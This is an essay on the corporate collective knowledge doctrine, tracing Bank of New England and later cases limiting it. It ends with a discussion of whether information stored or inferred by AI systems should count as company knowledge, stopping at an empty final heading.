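# The collective knowledge doctrine of United States v. Bank of New England and its application to AI

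## The 1987 case and the rule it set

The collective knowledge doctrine in American corporate law holds that a company knows the sum of what its employees learn within the scope of their jobs, even if no single employee knows all of it. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld a bank's conviction on 31 felony counts for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The rule has not been universally accepted since, as the law firm Covington notes in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). Some scholars now want to extend it to information held in AI systems.

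The doctrine addresses the problem of how to attribute a guilty mental state to a company. Most serious crimes require such a state, called mens rea, which may be knowledge or intent, but a company has no mind. Courts therefore treat the acts and mental states of employees as the company's own, which lawyers call imputation. The main rule for doing so is respondeat superior, which criminal courts borrowed from the law of civil wrongs. Under this rule, a company is liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases in 1909, in a prosecution of the New York Central railroad.

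Under respondeat superior, a company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed express instructions. But the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) that the doctrine is too narrow in another way, because prosecutors must find one employee who had all the knowledge that the crime requires. He gives the example of a gas pipeline that explodes. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly violate pipeline safety standards. Staff in the back office know the standards, crews in the field know how the company runs the pipeline, and nobody knows that the practice breaks the standards. Under respondeat superior, the company did not know either, whether the two offices failed to talk because of a technical fault or because an executive preferred it that way, so a company that understands this has a reason to keep them apart.

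Five mental states recur in the cases. Take a truck dispatcher as an example. He knows a truck is unsafe if he has read the mechanic's report of failed brakes and does not seriously doubt it. He acts with intent if he sends the truck out because he wants it to crash, say for the insurance money. He is reckless if he takes a known and substantial risk without justification, for example by sending a driver out after the driver has complained twice of a soft brake pedal. He is willfully blind if he believes the brakes have very probably failed and tells the mechanic to keep the report to himself. Courts then treat him as if he had read it. He has constructive knowledge if the report was in his tray and reading it was his job, even if he suspected nothing, because the law treats him as knowing what he should have found out. Constructive knowledge is close to negligence, the failure to take reasonable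 care, and most of the dispute over the collective knowledge doctrine is about whether it lets prosecutors pass negligence off as knowledge.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

The Currency Transaction Reporting Act and the Treasury's regulations under it required banks to file a report within fifteen days of any customer's cash transaction over $10,000. A willful failure to file was a misdemeanor. It became a felony, with a fine of up to $500,000, if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

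James McDonough withdrew large sums from corporate accounts at the Bank of New England's Prudential Branch several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he asked for blank counter checks, made them out to cash for $5,000 to $9,000 each, and presented two to four of them together to one teller. The teller recorded each check as a separate item and handed him a lump sum, always more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

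Retellings of the case often change these facts. Diamantis has individual tellers separately cashing checks for the same customer, and Connor Elliott's essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* has the customer use a different teller for each check, so that no teller saw the total. If that had happened, the case would be about adding up sums of money. But the First Circuit describes one visit, one teller and one wad of cash. It relied on these facts to reject the bank's first defense, that the regulations gave no fair warning that several small checks could make one reportable transaction. The regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and McDonough received one transfer each time. So the teller could see that more than $10,000 had crossed the counter, but the staff might not have known that a withdrawal made this way required a report.

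The grand jury had indicted the bank, three of its employees and McDonough, according to the District of Massachusetts' pretrial ruling in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1986). At trial, the judge directed an acquittal on a conspiracy charge, and five reporting counts failed because McDonough had taken cashier's checks on those days instead of currency. The two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, were acquitted of aiding the failure to file, and McDonough was acquitted of every charge. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts.

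### What the judge told the jury

The government had to prove that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and that it willfully failed to comply. The judge treated knowledge and willfulness as separate questions and gave the jury two ways to find each.

| | Through one employee | Through the bank as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | An employee, acting within the scope of the job, knew that a withdrawal made with several checks required a report | Several employees each knew a part of the requirement, and the parts together amounted to knowledge of it |
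| **Willfulness** | An employee, acting within the scope of the job, willfully failed to do what filing required | The failure to file resulted from flagrant organizational indifference |

The top right-hand cell is the collective knowledge doctrine. The judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", and that if employee A knew one facet of the currency reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. These are facets of a legal duty, so one employee might know that cash withdrawals over $10,000 require a form, and another that the number of checks makes no difference. The judge's illustration did not involve combining scattered facts about McDonough, and the evidence did not require jurors to do so.

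The judge treated willfulness differently from knowledge, defining it as acting voluntarily and intentionally, with the specific intent to disobey or disregard the law. To find the bank willful as an institution, jurors had to decide whether it had consciously avoided learning about and observing the reporting rules. She pointed them to the bank's efforts to teach its employees the law and check that they followed it, its stated policies and how it carried them out, and its response when information about the problem reached it in 1984 and 1985. Nobody asked the jury to combine partial intentions from different employees, and the appeals court never said that intent can be added up, an omission that later courts have emphasized. Still, flagrant organizational indifference is a state of the institution and need not belong to any particular employee, so the instruction let jurors find the bank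 willful without first finding that any employee was.

The two questions together also narrow the doctrine. An employee who intends to disobey a reporting rule must know the rule, and that employee's knowledge is already the bank's under respondeat superior. Combining what several employees knew therefore matters only where willfulness rests on organizational indifference. Under these instructions, the jury could never convict the bank on its employees' combined knowledge alone.

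The First Circuit upheld the indifference standard by citing Supreme Court decisions on regulatory statutes, including one about railroads that kept livestock confined too long in transit. That support is weaker than it appears, because the livestock case was a suit for a penalty, while the bank faced felony charges. As the Fifth Circuit recounted in *Steere Tank Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court in the livestock case distinguished acts "not in themselves wrong" from offenses involving turpitude, where willfulness generally means an evil purpose. The First Circuit itself had said a few paragraphs earlier that the statute the bank was charged under required specific intent to commit the crime. It answered that the Supreme Court had endorsed the indifference standard in both civil and criminal contexts, but did not explain how indifference amounts to specific intent.

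### The objection about poor communication

On appeal, the bank argued that the jury instruction on knowledge relieved the government of proving that the bank had violated a known legal duty. It said jurors could convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network that never brought together what its employees knew. It also argued that a company does not have an item of information if one part of the company has half of it and another part has the other half.

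The First Circuit replied that a company's acts are the acts of its employees, and that the law likewise imputes to the company the knowledge they acquire on the job. The court reasoned that companies divide duties and operations into smaller parts, which also divides knowledge among employees, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those pieces. Because the bank was compartmentalized in this way, as all large corporations are, the court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

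This is a strong argument about incentives. A company divides its work because it gains by doing so, and it would be odd if that division gave it an immunity that a sole trader working alone could not have. The court also had a fair point about symmetry. Nobody objects when a company performs a contract through the combined acts of fifty people who have never met, so a refusal ever to combine their knowledge needs some justification.

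The bank disputed that having pieces of information is the same as knowing what they add up to. It did not dispute that its employees' separate items of knowledge were, in some sense, its own. The court simply stated that the aggregate is the company's knowledge. Diamantis illustrates the difference with an example. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether she has five dollars, but she does not know that she has $4.94 until she does the sum. Read strictly, a rule that a company knows A, B and C attributes only those three items to it. To find that the company also knew a conclusion that follows from them, a court must impute the inference too, and a court that imputes every inference treats the company as logically omniscient. Diamantis thinks the First Circuit moved from the strict reading to one that also imputes inferences, probably without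 noticing.

The criticism applies better to the court's general statements than to the jury instruction it was reviewing. The judge told jurors that the bank knew of the requirement if what the separate employees knew "amounted to knowledge that such a requirement existed". The jury still had to decide whether the employees' knowledge added up to that, which is an easy inference when a reporting rule has two or three parts. The appeals court's general statements have no such limit. If a compartmentalized structure makes the instruction necessary, and all large corporations have one, then every large corporate defendant should face the instruction, however remote the employees and however difficult the inference.

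The jury instructions on willfulness protected the bank from conviction for mere carelessness. The court noted that, taken as a whole, they directed the jury not to convict for accidental, mistaken or inadvertent failures. That answers most of the objection, but not all of it. To decide whether the bank was flagrantly indifferent, jurors were to consider how well it had informed its employees and checked on them. Poor communication within the bank could therefore help prove both knowledge and willfulness, and a badly run bank differed from a criminal one only in that the criminal bank's indifference had to be flagrant.

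### How much the instruction mattered

The evidence gave the jury little reason to combine what different employees knew. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and had learned it from Murphy, the head teller. Under the ordinary rule, what either woman knew on the job counted as the bank's knowledge. Wong also testified that Murphy had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

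In May 1983, the month of the first charged withdrawal, a project coordinator told all branch managers and head tellers by memo that reportable transactions now included multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Under the branch manual, staff were to treat multiple transactions totaling $10,000 or more as one if they knew that a single customer had made them, and similar directions had been printed on the back of the report form since 1980. An auditor had discussed the point with both head tellers. Employees thought the withdrawals unusual, guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker, and suspected that he was arranging his checks to avoid a report. The First Circuit concluded that their failure even to ask whether the transactions were reportable could count as flagrant indifference.

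The collective instruction may have mattered, for two reasons. The jury acquitted Murphy and Orlandella, so it may not have believed Wong, or may have doubted that either head teller acted willfully. Wong also described only one deliberate decision not to file, while the bank was convicted of 31 failures, and the jury probably relied on organizational indifference for the other counts. But indifference establishes willfulness, not knowledge, and the memo had gone to every head teller. A juror who rejected Wong's testimony could still find that one person at the branch had been told the rule. The verdict does not show how the jurors reasoned. The instruction, the most cited on corporate knowledge in American law, probably made no difference to the result, and the appeals court could certainly have affirmed on narrower grounds.

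### The trucking cases

The First Circuit cited five earlier decisions in support of the instruction, four of them prosecutions of trucking companies. In 1997 Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein published the best-known attack on this line of cases, "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge". According to Elliott, they called the broadest reading of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" and argued that Bank of New England and its predecessors implicitly required the company to be willfully blind before a jury could pool what its employees knew. They also warned that a rule without that requirement could punish a company for negligence and force law-abiding firms to take massive and unwieldy precautions. The decisions partly support their argument.

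The clearest case of a court actually combining different employees' knowledge is the oldest, a 1951 Tenth Circuit decision about Inland Freight Lines. One employee knew what the drivers' logs contained, another knew what certain reports contained, and nobody knew that the two conflicted. The court attributed both employees' knowledge to the company, but it also reversed the conviction. Its 1953 opinion, on a second appeal, explained that the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that negligence, or a failure to check certain documents, could count as knowingly and willfully breaking the law. The bank made much the same objection in 1987, and the First Circuit cited the 1951 decision against it without mentioning the reversal.

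The District of Minnesota's *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (1971) followed the same pattern on worse facts. Sawyer used about 300 drivers a day and took in about 9,000 logs a month. Several logs placed a driver off duty or in another town when he was receiving a citation, usually for an overweight load. One set of employees handled the logs and another handled the citations, sometimes posting bail or paying the fine. The judge imputed the knowledge of both groups to the company. But the company also came close to willful blindness, because a federal inspector had warned its president about false logs in 1967 and raised the matter again in 1970, and the company responded that checking them would cost too much.

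The other cited cases rely less on combining what different employees knew than their citation suggests. In *Steere Tank Lines*, which the First Circuit cited for the basic rule of imputation, the terminal manager himself knew that drivers were falsifying their logs, so respondeat superior was enough. In the Eighth Circuit's *Riss & Company v. United States* (1958), the logs showed on their face that drivers had worked up to 15½ hours in a day when the limit was ten, and the clerk whose job was to check them reported nothing. No one admitted to knowing of the violations. The court upheld the conviction because "the means were present" to detect them and because so many failures in four months showed indifference. It relied on constructive knowledge and indifference, without pooling what different people knew. Willful blindness does not describe the case well either, since Riss ran an elaborate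 safety program, with patrol cars on the highways and a week's training at the University of Kansas for its best drivers.

The passage that the First Circuit quoted at length comes from the Western District of Virginia's *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974). The defendant, a trucking company worried about absenteeism, had begun issuing letters that recorded sick days as unexcused, and had explained the policy to drivers only by word of mouth. On two occasions, a driver's wife telephoned the dispatcher to say that her husband was ill or hurt, and the driver, on learning of the letter, called back and asked to work after all. The judge acquitted the company over the first driver but convicted it over the second and fined it $100. The outcomes differed because, by the second incident, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, which put the company on notice that its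 policy might be pushing sick men to drive. The company's knowledge therefore came from both the calls, which one employee had taken, and the grievance.

The company in that case did not deny knowing the safety regulation. The only dispute about knowledge was whether it knew that the drivers were ill. The log cases also pooled facts about what drivers had done. The First Circuit took a rule for combining facts and applied it to knowledge of the law, in a prosecution where such knowledge was an element of the crime, and did not mention the change.

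Hagemann and Grinstein are right, then, that these courts were not punishing companies for an innocent failure to connect two files. But they overstate how far the decisions share a finding of willful blindness. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had received no official warning and had no record of similar violations, and the judge convicted it for a "hands-off" attitude toward the safety rule. Indifference appears more consistently in the decisions, and it is a lower standard, since an indifferent company need not suspect anything or take any step to avoid finding out.

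Elliott objects to the willful blindness reading on different grounds. A willfully blind person avoids acquiring knowledge, but in these cases the employees already have the knowledge and nobody has put it together. Elliott argues that calling the company willfully blind therefore implies that it knows exactly what it is doing wrong and is also avoiding that knowledge. This is a contradiction only if we think of the company as a single mind. A manager can suspect that two departments would discover a violation if they compared records, and can make sure they never do, without knowing what either set of records contains. Diamantis points out a harder problem. Willful blindness in its usual form concerns a person's own ignorance, so an executive who keeps other people from learning something may not count as willfully blind.

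The jury instructions at the Bank of New England's trial are the most direct evidence against Hagemann and Grinstein's view that pooling employees' knowledge requires willful blindness. The judge told jurors that they could infer knowledge if a defendant consciously avoided learning about the reporting requirements. She then turned to the knowledge of individual employees and the sum of what they all knew. If pooling already required willful blindness, she would have had no reason to present the two separately. She returned to conscious avoidance later, as part of what the government had to show to prove that the bank acted willfully through organizational indifference.

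## How later courts limited the doctrine

In 1987 the First Circuit approved pooling what a bank's employees knew. When no single person had the required mental state, most later courts have allowed pooling to establish knowledge, but not recklessness, intent or fraud. The distinction is not clear-cut, because some statutes define knowledge to include recklessness and courts disagree about what the 1987 case decided.

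### Negligence does not add up to recklessness

In a prominent 2010 case, *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to apply the doctrine. The court relied on the facts prosecutors expected to prove, which the company did not concede. Julia McCauley, who had dementia and used a wheelchair, lived in a nursing home in Acton. After staff found her between the two sets of front doors in 1999, a physician ordered her to wear a WanderGuard bracelet at all times. The bracelet sounds an alarm and briefly locks the exits when the wearer comes near them. Her treatment sheet listed the order, and a night-shift nurse had to check the bracelet once a day and tick a box.

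In January 2004 the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to clean up the residents' sheets. The employee misunderstood and deleted many physicians' orders, including the one for McCauley's bracelet. Nursing home policy called for two nurses to check every sheet independently each month. Two nurses checked in February and missed the deletion, only one checked in March, and nobody checked in April. Gayle Edwards, a nursing supervisor, made the March check and one of the February checks. Other employees testified that they had discussed the deletions with her, but she denied knowing about them when she made her checks.

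On the night of April 16, a substitute nurse covered McCauley's unit. He did not know her and looked for a bracelet only if the treatment sheet called for one. Shortly before seven the next morning, an aide wheeled her to the nurses' station near the entrance. A few minutes later, she, without a bracelet, went out through both sets of doors, fell down eight steps and died.

A grand jury indicted the company for involuntary manslaughter and neglect of a resident. Prosecutors charged no employee. They planned to combine the deletion with the regular nurses' knowledge that McCauley needed the bracelet and other employees' knowledge that she kept trying to leave. They also planned to include the supervisor's knowledge of the deletion and failure to restore the order, and the substitute's failure to check. Manslaughter required wanton or reckless conduct, meaning going ahead despite a high likelihood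 of harm to others. The court held that a company is reckless only if at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, was reckless. It called the prosecutors' theory illogical because the theory turned several people's negligence into something worse than negligence. The court also saw a due process problem in convicting a company when none of its employees was as culpable as the crime requires.

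The court was right that ten people's carelessness does not add up to recklessness, but the prosecutors wanted to pool knowledge as well as carelessness. Their theory treated the company like a single nurse who knew that McCauley needed the bracelet, that she kept heading for the doors and that the order for it had disappeared from her sheet. If such a nurse had done nothing, a jury could well have found her reckless. The better reply is that recklessness involves a choice as well as knowledge, and if nobody at the home saw the whole risk, nobody chose to run it. The court mostly assumed this. Its ruling still let the prosecutors pursue the company under respondeat superior, since another judge had already found enough evidence against the supervisor to proceed on that basis.

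The prosecutors in *Life Care* relied on *Bank of New England*. The Massachusetts court answered that the bank had committed a federal regulatory offense, for which disregard of the statute and indifference to its requirements were enough, so the mental state at issue was "essentially only the requirement of knowledge". This is a strained reading of a statute that punished willful violations. The court also rejected pooling for the neglect charge because that statute applied to someone who "knowingly and wilfully" neglects a resident. It therefore treated willfulness as a bar to pooling under one statute and as little more than knowledge under the other. The court could have distinguished the cases more simply, because the bank's jurors pooled knowledge and then had to find willfulness separately, whereas the *Life Care* prosecutors wanted the pooled facts to supply the recklessness too.

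### Crimes that require only knowledge

In 2011, the Massachusetts Appeals Court turned this distinction into a two-part test in *Commonwealth v. Springfield Terminal Railway Company*. Prosecutors may pool employees' knowledge if the crime is statutory and did not exist at common law, and if knowledge is the only mental state it requires.

The case began on an August evening in 2006, when a locomotive in the Ayer railyard started leaking diesel. Two employees eventually saw fuel pouring out, and one of them reported that hundreds of gallons had spilled. Crews worked through the night with absorbent pads. When a vice-president asked about the spill at 6:30 the next morning, a train master told him it was about 100 gallons. State rules required a report to the environmental agency within two hours of learning of a spill of ten gallons or more. The agency learned of this one from an anonymous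 caller at 2:45 that afternoon. A federal inspector later calculated from the fueling and travel records that 947 gallons were missing.

The jury convicted four affiliated companies based on collective knowledge alone. Unlike the 1987 verdict, this one shows how the jurors reasoned, because the slips they filled in listed respondeat superior and collective knowledge separately.

Even so, the case may not have required much pooling of employees' knowledge. The employee who reported hundreds of gallons already knew everything the crime required the company to know. The jurors may instead have rejected respondeat superior because in Massachusetts it requires an individual who committed a crime, and the duty to report a spill fell on parties such as the site's owner or operator, not on a yard worker. If so, the doctrine relieved prosecutors of having to find a guilty employee. The trial judge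 also let jurors impute one company's knowledge to another if the companies had confusedly intermingled their activities. *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011), by the law firm Goodwin, called the use of collective knowledge against several companies at once unprecedented.

The Massachusetts Appeals Court applied the test to a much more serious crime, labor trafficking, in *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance, Inc.* (2022). Fernando Roland, a janitor for a family-owned cleaning company, allegedly took two immigrant women's passports and made them clean his assigned buildings at night under other people's names, leaving one of them with $20 to $25 a week. A trial judge had dismissed the indictments against the company. The appeals court agreed that the respondeat superior theory failed, because Roland was a low-level cleaner with no authority to engage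 other workers. But it revived the indictments on another theory, because the statute also punishes anyone who knowingly profits from forced labor.

It combined what five people knew with the company's own records:

- Juvenio Silva, an account manager, met one of the women three times and knew she was not the person whose name she was using. He asked whether she had a green card, and when she said it was in process, he told her to work under someone else's name.
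- Brandon Araujo, Roland's direct supervisor, found him at work sites with the women and believed he was "subbing people in and out for him". He took no action because management just wanted the buildings cleaned.
- Jose Felix, the director of operations, also knew of Roland's conduct. He and Araujo reported their concerns to Manny Martins Jr. and Lisa Martins Caldarone, the founder's children, who ran the company.
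- Time records showed Roland punching in at two places at once at least 14 times, and punching in to one site from another location 41 times.

The court did not need to rely on what Roland knew. The company argued that it should not be held responsible for a disloyal employee's knowledge, and the court replied that Silva and Araujo were not disloyal. The court also did not treat the records as a substitute for human knowledge, since it said that management knew about the irregular punching.

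The weak point is that the combined knowledge suggests timesheet fraud and off-the-books labor, rather than forced labor. The court identified no manager who knew that Roland had taken the passports or was controlling the women's pay, which are the facts that made the labor forced. It relied partly on willful blindness to make up for that missing knowledge. The court was also deciding only whether there was probable cause to indict, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

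*Martins Maintenance* also shows how far the rule has moved from its justification. *Life Care* had distinguished *Bank of New England* as a regulatory case, but few people would call labor trafficking a regulatory offense. The company relied on the other half of the test, arguing that the common law had long recognized peonage, or forced work to pay off a debt, but the court held that peonage was a different crime. Whether prosecutors can pool knowledge in Massachusetts therefore depends partly on the age of the offense, which is a poor guide to its seriousness.

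### When a statute defines knowledge

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit did not let the government prove a company's knowledge by pooling what its employees knew. The case arose under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that imposes triple damages on those who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The company, known as SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material, under contracts that required it to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest. The government alleged that SAIC was also working for firms in the recycling business, and that its invoices therefore falsely implied that its advice was free of conflicts.

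The Act defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no specific intent to defraud. The trial judge told jurors that they could find knowledge through one employee who met that standard. They could also treat what all employees knew as "one collective pool of information" and find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and awarded $78 for the breach of contract. The judgment came to about $6.5 million.

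The D.C. Circuit vacated the False Claims Act judgment and ordered a new trial. The instruction on pooled knowledge let jurors hold SAIC liable even if nobody there knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court thought this amounted to liability for negligence. Congress had written the Act's definition of knowledge to cover executives who ignore signs of wrongdoing, but it had not wanted to punish honest mistakes. The trial judge had told jurors that negligence was not enough, but the appeals court thought the pooling instruction had made that warning unclear.

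The court also answered the First Circuit's argument that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing up knowledge. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the Act already lets the government try to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. If the government can prove neither, Congress did not intend liability. This is a better argument than the one in *Life Care* because it explains why pooling is unnecessary under this statute. The argument does not apply to a statute that requires actual knowledge and does not cover recklessness.

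The court also said that jurors could have found SAIC reckless based on the actions of employees or on its "systems and structure". Under that reasoning, an organization can be at fault even when no individual is guilty, which *Life Care* seems to exclude.

All three courts that discussed *Bank of New England* at length read it more narrowly than it was decided. *Life Care* said that the bank's guilt rested on a supervisor's individual liability. *Springfield Terminal* said that only respondeat superior could supply the bank's willfulness, and the D.C. Circuit said that the wrongful intent depended on specific employees. None of them discussed the instruction that let jurors find willfulness in flagrant organizational indifference, so the case is weak authority for their limits, though the limits may be sound.

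### Securities fraud

The largest body of law on the subject comes from investors' suits under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Investors must prove scienter, here meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and their complaint must state facts that support a strong inference of it. Most of these suits end in dismissal or settlement, so the pleading requirements often decide the case.

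Courts and commentators often confuse whether a complaint must name the guilty employee with whether any employee must be guilty at all. A court can excuse investors from naming anyone, since they have not yet seen the company's files, and still require that a guilty employee exist. Only a court that drops this second requirement accepts collective scienter.

| Decision | Must the complaint name the guilty employee? | Must some employee be guilty? |
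|---|---|---|
| *Southland* (Fifth Circuit, 2004) | Usually | Yes |
| *WorldCom* (federal trial court in New York, 2005) | No | No |
| *Tellabs* (Seventh Circuit, 2008) | No | Yes |
| *Dynex* (Second Circuit, 2008) | No | Apparently, by the time of trial |
| *Jackson v. Abernathy* (Second Circuit, 2020) | No | Yes, with a possible exception for dramatic falsehoods |

Under *Southland*, courts consider only the knowledge of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. *WorldCom* is the outlier, and *Life Care* cited it as contrary authority that allows courts to impute a mental state to a company from collective knowledge and intent.

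Both sides use an example from *Tellabs*. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer fraud without knowing who was responsible, because officials who knew the truth would have had to approve such an announcement. The court would be inferring from the size of the lie that some individual was guilty, although the example is often cited for collective scienter. Emily Erickson, then a law student at Columbia, makes this distinction in *Structural Scienter* (2024), and suggests that *Dynex*, often cited as a collective scienter case, may also involve an anonymous culprit. She explains that the confusion persists because investors can always imagine an unnamed executive whom everyone with a piece of the truth had told. If that gets them past a motion to dismiss, the company will probably settle before they have to identify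 anyone.

*Jackson* shows how demanding the standard remains. According to a 2020 memorandum by the law firm Cahill Gordon, investors accused two companies of overstating the safety of a surgical gown for treating patients with diseases such as Ebola. Three lower-level employees had testified in another case that the gown's problems were well known inside the companies. The Second Circuit still found no scienter, because nothing connected those employees to the public statements. The investors had to show fraud by someone who made or helped disseminate the statements, or a falsehood so dramatic that the court could infer fraud from it.

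According to Erickson, the Ninth Circuit has said that collective scienter might be available in some cases but has never relied on it, and in 2022 it questioned whether the theory was viable. The Sixth Circuit counts the state of mind of senior managers who knew of a false statement and tolerated it, even if they had no part in making it. The First, Third, Eighth and Tenth Circuits had left the question open.

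### The case for collective scienter

The best argument for collective scienter is deterrence. If only the speaker's state of mind counted, a company could avoid liability by having an uninformed spokesperson make its announcements. *Southland* makes this harder by also counting the state of mind of people who approve a statement or supply information for it. But as Erickson points out, any rule that requires a guilty individual still rewards a company for keeping information scattered. Such a rule also fails where deterrence matters most, because if General Motors announced a million imaginary sales and nobody had lied, no individual would be liable, and only a judgment against the company would give it a reason to fix what went wrong.

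Erickson nevertheless rejects the strong form of the theory. Nobody can know that facts scattered among thousands of employees would, if combined, contradict a press release, so a company can do little that is useful in response to the threat of liability, and may simply disclose less. Shareholders also bear the cost, and the fraud may already have hurt some of them. The objection is persuasive when the facts are trivial and widely scattered, but much weaker when a company could easily have put them together, for example by sending a draft announcement to the department it describes.

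Erickson bases her proposal on that difference. Courts should ask whether the company could have prevented the fraud at reasonable cost, and should look for its intent in decisions about structure and compliance, as federal sentencing guidelines for organizations already do in part. A company that arranged its reporting lines to keep bad news from its executives would have scienter even if no speaker did. This places fault on decisions that someone could have made differently. But Erickson would also count unreasonably weak compliance efforts, and unreasonableness is the test for negligence. Courts would need to explain how a badly designed reporting system shows an intent to deceive investors, since the aim of deterring fraud does not alone establish that intent.

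A federal court in New Jersey suggested a narrower version in *In re Celgene Corporation, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2024). Investors said Celgene had told the market it would soon apply for approval of a new drug while its staff knew the application might be incomplete. Regulators refused to accept the application in February 2018. The court looked for one person with scienter whose state of mind it could impute to the company. It found enough evidence against two executives who had seen the regulators' warnings and helped review the company's filings. It excluded a managing director who had worked closely on the drug, because nothing showed that he knew of the public statements.

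In a footnote, the court suggested that pooling knowledge might be acceptable if it covered only the people who had directly prepared and vetted the statement. It borrowed the idea from a separate rule for police searches, which lets courts combine what officers working closely together know. This limit would answer the usual complaint that one part of a company does not know what another is doing, because the people involved would be working on the same document. It would also have excluded Celgene's managing director. It would not settle whether several people's honest but incomplete beliefs can together amount to an intent to deceive.

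Neither side had argued for this approach, so the court did not decide whether to adopt it. The parties settled for $239 million, and the court gave final approval in May 2026, according to the investors' law firm, Kessler Topaz (*Celgene Corp Inc*).

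## When information inside an AI system counts as company knowledge

The Bank of New England rule combines what employees know, so it leaves out a fact that no employee knows. Suppose a trucking company replaces its dispatcher with an AI system that assigns trucks to routes. Sensors on one truck record falling brake pressure and the system logs a warning, but nobody opens the log before the truck crashes. Under respondeat superior, the company did not know about the brake problem, and combining its employees' knowledge does not change that result, because none of them knew anything about the problem.

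Courts can already deal with some unread logs. They can apply constructive knowledge if checking the log was somebody's job, or willful blindness if a manager suspected bad brakes and told staff not to look into it. Neither doctrine covers cases where the crime requires actual knowledge and nobody suspected anything, and this gap grows as software takes over work that employees used to do.

How far to close it depends partly on the form the information takes. Raw brake readings in a database are only stored. They are retrievable if an employee who asked which trucks had failing brakes would quickly get a correct answer. They are understood once the system has worked out that a particular truck's brakes will probably fail. "Understood" means that the system has drawn this inference and can use it, not that the software is conscious. In Diamantis's example of the person handed three sums of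 money, the readings correspond to the three sums, and the prediction that the brakes will probably fail corresponds to their total.

### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis (2020) argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that courts must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. He borrowed the idea from the philosophy of mind, where Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on Fifty-Third Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on Fifty-Third Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook,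 because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

The legal argument does not depend on whether they are right about Otto, since Diamantis only wants courts to treat companies *as if* their minds included their computers. His main reason, which he gives in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, is about incentives. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state for courts to impute to the company. A bank whose trading algorithm buys shares on inside information may therefore escape liability it would face if a human trader had bought them. This rewards companies for automating before anyone has tested the software properly. Diamantis argues that a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role should have the same mental state, in law, as one whose employees behave the same way.

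Diamantis accepts that respondeat superior is enough to hold a company liable when an employee designs an algorithm to break the law, but he expects such cases to be rare. A careless programmer lacks the knowledge or purpose that many statutes require, and an algorithm that learns its own methods can cause harm even when everyone involved is innocent.

The notebook is a poor analogy for a log that nobody reads. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he consults it routinely, can get at it easily and trusts its contents. But in an automated company, the reader can be software. If the routing system checks brake readings each time it assigns a truck, the company's operations depend on those readings much as Otto depends on his notebook. The analogy therefore supports counting information that a system uses in doing an employee's job, but gives little support to counting everything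 on a server.

Parity has a harder problem with evidence. Diamantis wants courts to infer a company's mental state from its pattern of behavior, but the same pattern can have different explanations. In one of his examples, a lending platform's approvals disadvantage one racial group but might have a business justification. If human loan officers had made the decisions, a court could look for emails or testimony showing which explanation was true. An algorithm may leave no comparable evidence, and a court that inferred purpose from the results alone would nearly eliminate the requirement to prove purpose.

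Courts also risk counting too much information as company knowledge. In a 1992 insurance case, a federal court in Pennsylvania warned that imputing everything every employee knows "would likely paralyze a corporation", and servers hold far more than employees remember. In his 2019 article on corporate knowledge, Diamantis proposed a limit on inferences from what employees know, which could also apply to inferences from what servers hold. A court would consider how much effort the company would need to gather and process the information so that an employee could know the conclusion, and how obvious the conclusion is, judged by whether similar companies have systems that would reach it. The easier and more obvious the inference, the more readily a court should treat the company as knowing the conclusion.

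Diamantis expected that effort would fall as compliance technology improved, so under his test a company comes to know more as its software gets better, even if its staff learn nothing. Obviousness has a different weakness, which is that a careless industry sets its own standard. If no trucking company reads its brake logs, a warning in them is not obvious. Diamantis compares obviousness to reasonableness, which is the test for negligence rather than knowledge. He replies that criminal law already punishes some states that are not knowledge but are equally blameworthy, such as willful blindness. That is true, but a willfully blind person suspects something, whereas a company can fall behind its competitors without suspecting anything.

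### When an algorithm's conduct is the company's

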